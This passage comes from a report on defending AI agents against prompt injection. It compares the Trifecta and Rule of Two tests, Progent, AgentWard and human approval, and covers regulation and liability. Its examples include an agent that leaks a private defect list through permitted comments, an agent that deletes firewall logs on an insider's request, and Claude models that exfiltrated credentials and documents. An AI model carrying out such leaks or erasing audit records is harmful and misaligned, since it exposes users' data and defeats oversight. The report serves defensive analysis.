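| Input | "Exposure to untrusted content" | A: "process untrustworthy inputs" |
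| Access | "Access to your private data" | B: "access to sensitive systems or private data" |
| Action | Ability to communicate externally "in a way that could be used to steal your data" | C: "change state or communicate externally" |
| Rule | Avoid having all three | Have at most two in a session, unless a person or another reliable check supervises the agent |

Willison is concerned with data theft. Meta's rule also covers damage to systems, so B includes sensitive systems and C includes any change of state. Meta intends the rule to apply only until research makes it possible to detect and refuse injections reliably.

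The triage agent has all three capabilities under either definition. Willison describes nearly the same case, in which GitHub's own server for connecting agents could read public issues, open private repositories and create pull requests. Taking tools away from the triage agent shows where the two tests differ:

| Tool removed | Trifecta | Rule of Two | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
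| None | present | broken | The agent publishes the defect list |
| `read_file` | absent | satisfied (A and C) | The agent posts a link to malware |
| `post_comment` | absent | broken, because `write_file` changes state | The agent writes an attacker's instruction into the triage log |
| `post_comment` and `write_file` | absent | satisfied (A and B) | The agent gives the maintainer false advice |

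The third row matters because the coding agent reads the log. Meta's test catches this danger, but Willison's misses it because it checks only for a way to send data out. Both tests accept the agent in the second row, although an attacker can still use it to post malware links. AWS's stricter test would catch that too, because it also covers agents without access to private data.

The owner could instead keep every tool and have the agent handle only issues from trusted maintainers. That would satisfy both tests, but the public would get no answers.

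Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. The triage agent could read the issue and post "Thanks, we'll look into it". The runtime would then disable `post_comment` and `write_file` for the rest of the session before allowing `read_file`. The agent could compare the issue with the defect list and report the result to a maintainer, but it could no longer publish anything.

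Both tests apply to one agent at a time, and Meta's also applies to one session at a time. Splitting the triage agent in two can therefore satisfy both tests and still leave the slow yes-or-no leak. The log can carry an attacker's text into the next session, so Meta's rule works only if the owner counts the log as untrusted input.

### Progent: rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy engine that has rules on the names and arguments of tools and refuses any call that no rule allows.

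Writing rules for every task by hand would take too long, so a language model writes the first policy from the user's request. It reads only the request at that stage, before any untrusted data arrives. After each tool result, the model may propose an update. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. A solver checks whether the new policy *P*′ satisfies:

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

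Progent automatically applies policy updates that only remove permissions, but somebody has to approve any update that would add them. An attacker who misleads the model that writes the policies therefore can't expand the agent's permissions without that approval.

With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. On ASB, another benchmark of injection attacks, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. Shi and colleagues report little loss of usefulness. However, they had Progent approve every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user. These results therefore show how well the model wrote policies, but are weak evidence for the guarantee, which depends on somebody refusing bad expansions. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6 per cent of updates were expansions, so a reviewer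 would have few decisions to make.

A sensible policy would allow the triage agent to read issue 412, open the defect list, write to the log and post under issue 412. The leak uses exactly those calls. Progent's rules can restrict arguments to listed values or patterns, so the owner can prevent the leak by limiting comments to a few fixed replies. If comments can contain any text, Progent can't trace where that text came from.

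*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because its guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and a hostile tool result may lead to looser policies. The paper also says Progent doesn't address attacks that only change what the agent tells its user.

### An adaptive test of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues argue that defences outside the model, including FIDES and Progent, might have the same problem as the filters that Nasr and colleagues broke, because researchers have tested them mostly against fixed attacks. In June 2026 they tested Progent against adaptive attacks. They work for LaunchSafe, which is building its own security tools on the same principle, and their results have not been peer reviewed.

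They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both to run the agent and to write Progent's policies. The test covered eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings, each paired with every injection task in the same setting. They ran it without a defence, with Progent under AgentDojo's standard attack, and with Progent under an attack they wrote to mislead its policy-writing model. The table shows percentages averaged over three runs.

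| | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks succeeded, banking | 19.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Attacks succeeded, Slack | 58.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Attacks succeeded, workspace | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Attacks succeeded, average | 25.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Tasks completed under attack, average | 45.2 | 27.1 | 25.8 |

Progent cut successful attacks to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one. This is encouraging but could mean that the adaptive attack was weak. Narisetty and colleagues think its wording probably made the agent itself less likely to obey. In banking, the adaptive attack did better by 1.8 percentage points. They dismiss this difference as within one standard deviation, but the standard deviations they report are only 0.7 and 1.3 points. Three runs are too few to tell whether the difference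 is real.

The drawbacks were much greater than in Shi and colleagues' tests. Task completion fell by 18 percentage points, and the defended agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. A stronger policy-writing model might reduce the drop in task completion.

Narisetty and colleagues did not test attacks that use only permitted actions, though they name that test as the next experiment. The triage leak is such an attack, so their results don't show whether Progent would stop it.

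### Human approval

Human approval assumes that the reviewer pays attention and understands the request, but neither is guaranteed. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore also arranged an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers were shown a clearly dangerous command in one prompt partway through a coding session. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time. Their refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

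Auto mode's classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that it missed. Adding the testers' decisions to the classifier's would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The testers were working on somebody else's project in a test environment, so they may have been less careful than people protecting their own code. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it was making auto mode the default.

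Asking for approval less often can reduce approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing Claude Code cut permission prompts by 84 per cent in the company's own use. The agent can work freely inside the sandbox and asks only when it needs something outside. A session with 60 prompts would have about ten, few enough to keep the reviewer in the more attentive early period seen in the later experiment. Even in that period, testers missed five out of six dangerous commands. The larger benefit of the sandbox is that many actions no longer depend on a reviewer.

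Configuring a sandbox takes back some of the effort it saves. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. Claude Code's built-in sandbox also covers only shell commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's file tools and the servers that connect it to outside services run directly on the user's machine. If the triage agent posted comments through such a server, the sandbox wouldn't cover `post_comment`.

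Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of whole plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. They probably reject some plans more for quality than for safety, but the difference suggests that people examine a few substantial decisions more closely than many small ones. On the triage project, a maintainer who sees only the comments the agent drafted after opening the defect list is more likely to read them than one who approves every tool call.

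### AgentWard: monitoring the whole run

Layered monitoring looks for an attack at several stages, on the assumption that one check will notice what another missed. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTWARD*, divide an agent's run into five stages and give each its own layer of protection:

- *Initialisation.* Check add-ons, settings and permissions before the agent starts.
- *Input.* Look for injections in messages, documents and tool results.
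- *Memory.* Check changes to stored information, so that an attack can't persist.
- *Decision.* Compare the proposed action with the user's request.
- *Execution.* Restrict or block dangerous actions.

The layers share a record of warnings. In one of Zhang and colleagues' two case studies, a user installs an add-on with hidden instructions. The first layer detects that the add-on's contents don't match its description, but its confidence is too low to block the add-on, so it records a warning. When the agent later plans to send out a sensitive file, the decision layer reads the warning and detects that the plan departs from the user's request, and the execution layer blocks the action.

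Zhang and colleagues built a prototype for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. They demonstrated it on the two cases but did not report attack success rates, false alarms or how much running five layers slows the agent.

On the triage project, the decision layer has the best chance of stopping the leak, because publishing an entire private list isn't part of answering a bug report. In the prototype, that layer is a language model acting as a judge, and an attacker could mislead it too. The execution layer searches for patterns of dangerous commands, and a GitHub comment doesn't look like a dangerous command.

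Five layers are also less independent than they seem. If three checks each missed half of all attacks independently, only one attack in eight would get past all three. But if one model classifies an attack as harmless, the next may too, and Nasr and colleagues' attacks still worked against several filters combined. Zhang and colleagues use different types of check to reduce this problem, but haven't measured how often the checks fail together.

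### Complements and replacements

Capability limits can replace detailed flow control when an agent's job still makes sense without one of its capabilities. If maintainers post all replies and log entries themselves, the triage agent needs only `read_issue` and `read_file`, and nobody has to label anything to keep the agent from publishing the list. This is a simple form of segmentation, since software has to enforce the limit on tools.

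A policy engine can replace labels when a rule can describe every safe action in advance, as with fixed replies or payments to known suppliers. For free text, it needs labels or somebody's judgement.

Filters, model training, human approval and monitoring can only complement segmentation. They make a successful attack less likely but don't limit the damage if one succeeds. During an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 repeats. Its training and filters are meant to catch departures from what the user wants, but here the request came from the user. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and outgoing connections would have helped.

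Segmentation can permit a harmful action, so it needs the other approaches too. Anthropic's office agent, Claude Cowork, ran in a virtual machine that could contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account through the approved Anthropic address. Until someone found this gap, the only protection was the model's resistance to the malicious file. Anthropic fixed the leak by accepting only requests with the virtual machine's own credential.

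## Government guidance and data protection law

Anthropic could fix the Claude Cowork leak because it controlled both the virtual machine and the service that received the data. A company that sends customer data to another company's agent usually controls only its own systems. Governments have published advice on securing agents, and data protection law sets some of the two companies' obligations to the customer and to each other.

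### What the Five Eyes agencies recommend

CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote this non-binding advice with partners from across the five countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

The agencies' strictest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Taken literally, this rules out the issue-triage agent, because the defect list describes unpatched security holes. But the agencies also give detailed advice on high-impact actions, so they evidently expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks.

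Organisations should separate agents by function, control what one agent passes to another and put high-risk agents in their own domains. No agent should be able to write to the logs. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The insider isn't in the privileged IT group, but the agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. Removing the agent's write access would protect the logs regardless of who made the request.

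Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity in a registry, and other systems should refuse any agent that isn't listed. The agent should prove its identity again before every privileged call, and a central policy decision point should check each request. Agents are not allowed to change their own privileges. If one agent delegates work to another, the permission should expire and the system should record who granted it.

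The agencies also suggest that several agents approve each medium-risk action, and that a person also approve high-risk ones. This could catch random mistakes, but agents running on the same model may all miss the same attack.

The agencies give less detailed advice on data. They recommend that agents consider how far they can trust a source, and that organisations check information wherever it enters or leaves the system. They also recommend adapting data-loss prevention software, which looks for sensitive data on its way out, to the way agents behave. The agencies offer no scheme for labelling data by secrecy and no procedure for relaxing a restriction.

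Network egress is one of their examples of an action that may need human approval. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary.

### NIST's unfinished work

By late October 2026, NIST had published principles and voluntary practices for agents but was still preparing its detailed security guidance. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes a programme launched in February that prioritises industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity.

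Work on identity has gone furthest. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to show how companies can apply existing identity standards to their agents. They asked the public how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need, and how to track the prompts and data that lead to an action. They left external agents from untrusted sources out of the initial project, so it would not cover some of the hardest exchanges between companies.

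NIST received more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. On 27 October it followed up with ten design principles. An agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The system should keep an agent's permissions separate from its decisions about what to try, and record its actions where the agent can't alter them. NIST acknowledges that standards and technology don't yet meet every principle. It plans a practice guide with worked examples from its laboratory.

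NIST's *Back to the Future* warns against shortcuts that companies already take, such as giving an agent a person's password or a key that never expires. It also warns of approval fatigue, which attackers already exploit by flooding people with login prompts until they accept one. An agent that is allowed to ask its user for more information can also ask for a password.

NIST is also adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists single agents and multi-agent systems among five proposed uses. The project page offers an outline for predictive AI but no draft for agents. "Super intelligence" in the title means AI, because an executive order of 29 September directed US agencies to change the term.

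On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA released ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that they include notifying the government and confirming containment before agents resume work. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices cover significant actions an agent takes without instruction and against its operator's controls. An action that an attacker causes through prompt injection counts as instructed. The practices therefore seem to cover the Hugging Face attack but not the triage leak.

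TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, objects to that exclusion and points out that the practices address the organisations that run the agents but leave out the outsiders whose systems the agents enter. The criticism is fair for this document, but NIST plans others. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST will revise its general incident guidance and is considering one part on cyberattacks involving AI and another on misuse and malfunction. The triage leak would probably belong in the part on cyberattacks.

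In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It advises organisations to limit risks before deployment, keep people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls and help users act responsibly. It puts more emphasis than NIST's identity work on who is accountable inside an organisation, but it doesn't give customers a right to compensation, which would have to come from law.

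### How the GDPR applies to an agent

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies whenever an agent handles information about an identifiable person. It has no separate rules for agents.

Suppose a customer tells a retailer's support agent that her washing machine is leaking and that she can't go to a launderette because she is having chemotherapy. The agent contacts a repair company's agent to book a visit. The repair company needs her name, address, phone number, machine model and a description of the fault. The retailer's agent forwards her whole message, including the mention of chemotherapy.

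A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Both must be people or organisations, so an agent can't be either. The retailer is a controller. If the repair company only books visits on the retailer's instructions, it is probably a processor, and Article 28 requires a contract between them. If it also uses the fault reports to sell its own warranties, it has chosen a new purpose and becomes a controller for that use.

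An agent can complicate these roles while it works. If the repair company's agent finds an online translation service and sends it the complaint, the agent may have brought in another processor, which Article 28 requires the retailer to authorise. A list of approved tools therefore helps with legal compliance as well as security.

The purpose limitation principle requires a company to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to use it later in ways incompatible with them. If the retailer's agent remembers the chemotherapy and uses it to choose advertisements, the retailer will struggle to argue that this is compatible with the original purpose. A confidentiality label that records only who may read the data can fail to prevent such misuse. The repair company may be allowed to read the data to book a visit but not to sell warranties, so the label would also need to record the purpose.

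The UK has its own version of the GDPR, with the same basic principles. In a January 2026 report, *ICO tech futures: Agentic AI*, the UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warned that organisations may define their purposes for using personal data too broadly in order to allow for open-ended tasks. The regulator also says that organisations remain responsible for the agents they use.

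The minimisation principle in Article 5 limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. Details of the illness aren't necessary for this booking, and because they are health data, using them needs extra legal justification, such as explicit consent. A form with five fields would stop the agent from forwarding the whole message. The fault description field would still need a check, because an agent could write "leaking, customer having chemotherapy" there.

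Article 32 of the GDPR requires security measures appropriate to the risk, taking account of cost and available technology. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency that a breach alone doesn't prove poor security, but that the controller has to prove its measures were appropriate. A retailer that had only told its model to keep customer data private would probably struggle to prove that.

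**Erasure.** If the customer has a valid claim to erasure, the retailer must delete her data without undue delay. It must also inform each recipient of the data unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Deleting data from an agent's memory is difficult even inside one company. Here the retailer also needs data lineage, because it can't pass on the request if it doesn't know that its agent contacted the repair company.

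### Which EU AI Act duties reach an agent

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems mainly by how they are used and doesn't treat agents as a separate category. Amendments in July 2026 postponed its rules for high-risk systems. The table shows the duties most likely to matter for an agent.

| Duty | Who or what it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation, plus risk assessment for the most capable models (Articles 53 and 55) | Companies that provide general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
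| Telling people that they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | Agents that interact directly with people, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Risk management, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity (Articles 9 to 15) | Agents in listed high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing credit | 2 December 2027 |
| The same high-risk duties | Agents that serve as safety components in certain regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

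The retailer's support agent is unlikely to be high-risk, because booking a repair isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The customer must be able to tell that she is writing to an AI system, but the Act's logging and cybersecurity rules won't apply, though the GDPR's security duty already does. If the retailer used the same agent to screen job applicants, the high-risk rules would apply to that use. A retailer that repurposed a bought-in product this way could also take on the provider's duties.

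The Agentic Trust Framework maps its incident response element to Article 62 of the Act. In the adopted Act, Article 73 covers serious incidents, while Article 62 concerns support for small companies and start-ups. The mistake probably comes from the European Commission's 2021 proposal, where Article 62 covered incident reports.

The error matters because a circuit breaker and a kill switch don't satisfy Article 73. The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authorities, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of it and sooner in the most serious cases. A company that followed the framework's reference would not find this deadline.

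Article 10, "Data and data governance", concerns the data that developers use to train, validate and test a high-risk system. The framework's data governance element, despite its similar name, covers what an agent reads and writes while it runs. Masking personal data in a support agent's output is therefore little evidence of compliance with Article 10. Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, is a closer match for controls against prompt injection.

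### Labels between two companies

The complaint needs a confidentiality label before the retailer's agent sends it. The retailer is in the best position to set the label because it knows where the data came from and why the customer provided it. If the repair company is the retailer's processor, the retailer can also include the label in its instructions to the company.

The repair company, however, shouldn't accept an integrity label from the retailer's agent, because a hijacked agent could mark an attacker's text as trusted. The repair company has to decide for itself how much to trust the message. Even an honest retailer's message can contain untrusted text, because the customer wrote the complaint.

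Combining data creates a harder problem, which Booth and colleagues leave open. They ask how to set the sensitivity of information that an agent has aggregated, and how to tell whether a user may see the result. The customer's address may have a low sensitivity label, and so may a note that she is out every Tuesday morning. Under the usual rule for combining labels:

low ⊔ low = low

But a burglar who has both facts knows when the house is empty. The repair company needs both to arrange a visit, so the retailer can't withhold one. Someone who knows the work has to identify such combinations and write a rule for them, such as allowing only the scheduling tool to read both.

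### Permission to relax a label

The repair company may need to know that the customer can't move the machine herself. The retailer could keep "chemotherapy" private and release only "needs help moving the machine". This is declassification, and several parties could be given the authority to approve it.

The retailer can write a fixed rule that allows a few practical details but not the reason for them. Staff can inspect the rule in advance, and it works for routine bookings, but an employee would have to decide unusual cases. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also leave the choice of approval points to designers and operators.

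The customer could approve the exact wording. She knows best what she wants to keep private, but she may not understand how the repair company will store her data. NIST's warning about approval fatigue applies if the agent asks her about every field. The retailer would still have a duty to secure the data even if she approved the wording.

The repair company shouldn't relax the label on its own while it acts as a processor, because the GDPR limits it to the retailer's documented instructions. If it is a controller, it makes its own decisions about the data and must answer for them. The two companies therefore need to settle their roles before their agents exchange anything. Neither agent should have the authority to relax the label, since an attacker who hijacked it could then approve the leak.

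### Who answers for a leak

Suppose an attacker sends the repair company a request with a hidden instruction. The company's agent follows it and emails the week's bookings to the attacker. The list includes the customer's illness, which the retailer should never have sent to the repair company.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* calls agent security a shared responsibility. The Forum is an industry body for companies that develop advanced AI models. Its division of roles looks like this in the repair example:

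| Role | In this example | What the Forum expects |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The companies behind the models | Anticipate likely uses and defend against prompt injection and poisoned memory |
| Deployer | The retailer and the repair company, each for its own agent | Use sandboxes and least privilege, check inputs and outputs, watch for unusual behaviour and keep audit logs where appropriate |
| Tool or harness provider | The maker of the booking software | Supply components for agent systems |
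| Third party | The repair company, from the retailer's side | Possibly detect what the other agent has authority to do |
| User | Whoever chooses the agent and its permissions | Understand the risks, grant permissions carefully and revoke them when necessary |

This helps to assign security work, and the Forum sensibly argues that guidance for each party should cover the layers it controls. But the roles overlap, as the repair company is both a deployer and a third party. The customer doesn't fit well under "user", because she can write to the retailer's agent but can't see or change its permissions. The Forum also doesn't say who pays when several parties have each done part of their job badly. Its member companies have an interest in a division that gives deployers and users much of the responsibility.

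Under Article 82 of the GDPR, a customer harmed by unlawful processing can claim full compensation from any controller or processor that shares responsibility for it. She doesn't have to work out each company's share. The company that pays can then recover part of the money from the others.

The retailer sent unnecessary health data, so it would have trouble proving that it was in no way responsible. A processor is liable if it breaches its own GDPR duties or goes beyond the controller's instructions. The repair company would therefore face scrutiny of its security, and could also face the argument that its agent exceeded the retailer's instructions by sending the email. Under the US incident practices, the attacker's hidden text makes the action "instructed", but for a processor under the GDPR, only the controller's instructions count. Courts would have to decide whether an injected action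 puts a careful processor outside those instructions.

The deadlines for reporting a breach also depend on each company's role. A processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. The controller then normally has 72 hours after learning of the breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The retailer's contract should say whom the repair company must contact and what evidence it must provide, because the technical standards for passing identity and authority between the two agents are still incomplete.

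It is harder for a retailer to place obligations on model and tool suppliers if it has no contract with them. For high-risk systems, Article 25 of the AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider and most suppliers of components, though many free and open-source tools are exempt. The rule doesn't cover a repair booking. MeriTalk reports that participants in NIST's incident workshop also asked for clear responsibilities across vendors, but a voluntary guide can't create a contract between companies that have never dealt with each other.

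### How long to keep the logs

Investigators want long and detailed logs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend recording prompts, tool calls, memory interactions, internal reasoning and actions. They also want a person to review any request to delete audit records. In the repair example, those records would contain several copies of the customer's health data at both companies.

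TechRadar's contributor gives reasons to keep logs for months. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to police went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened, and Google took about four months to confirm another. Logs kept for only 30 days could have expired before the outside victims in any of these cases began to investigate. A 90-day limit would have covered the first two delays but not the third.

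The GDPR allows a company to keep identifiable data only as long as its purposes require, but doesn't set a number of days. Possible future usefulness is therefore a weak reason to store every complaint in full. The AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping the automatic logs of high-risk systems, subject to other law, including data protection law. That minimum doesn't apply to the repair agents, and it doesn't permit other companies to keep everything for six months.

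The Frontier Model Forum lists monitoring that preserves privacy among its open research problems, but a partial solution is already available. The retailer could delete the full messages after a month. For a year, it could keep a short record of which agent sent which fields to whom, with a customer number instead of a name. This record would still be personal data as long as the company could match the number to the customer, but it would show who received her data without repeating her diagnosis.

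The drawback is that if investigators discovered an attack after two months, they could trace the data but might no longer have the paragraph that misled the agent. The retailer could save the full text when an alert occurs, but this wouldn't help with attacks that nobody noticed. A person who reviews deletion requests also needs a deadline, since the GDPR generally gives the retailer one month to respond to a customer's erasure request.

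### Self-assessment and outside audit

Under the EU AI Act, providers can assess most of the listed high-risk uses themselves, without an outside audit. Biometric systems are the main exception. Self-assessment is cheap, and the developer knows the system best, but it depends on the developer examining its own work critically. Microsoft's self-assessment against the Agentic Trust Framework, for example, didn't measure how many attacks its toolkit stopped.

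Official guidance tends to favour outside checks for riskier cases. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regular third-party reviews of systems with high privileges. According to the National Law Review, the US incident practices suggest independent auditors. Under the GDPR, a processor must allow the controller to audit it. Approved certification can help a company demonstrate compliance but doesn't reduce the company's responsibility.

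While standards remain unfinished, auditors can confirm that each agent has an identity and that a policy engine checks its calls, but still miss a harmful flow between two agents that both pass. A small retailer may also be unable to afford an audit of every partner, or to persuade a large partner to accept one.

For the repair booking, self-assessment is probably enough for controls that the other company can easily check, such as a fixed form with five fields, but it isn't enough for a claim that an agent will keep free text private under attack. The two companies could test that claim together, using invented customers. They could put a fake diagnosis in a complaint, plant an instruction in a repair request, and see whether the diagnosis reaches an outside address. They would need to repeat the test after either company changed its model or tools.
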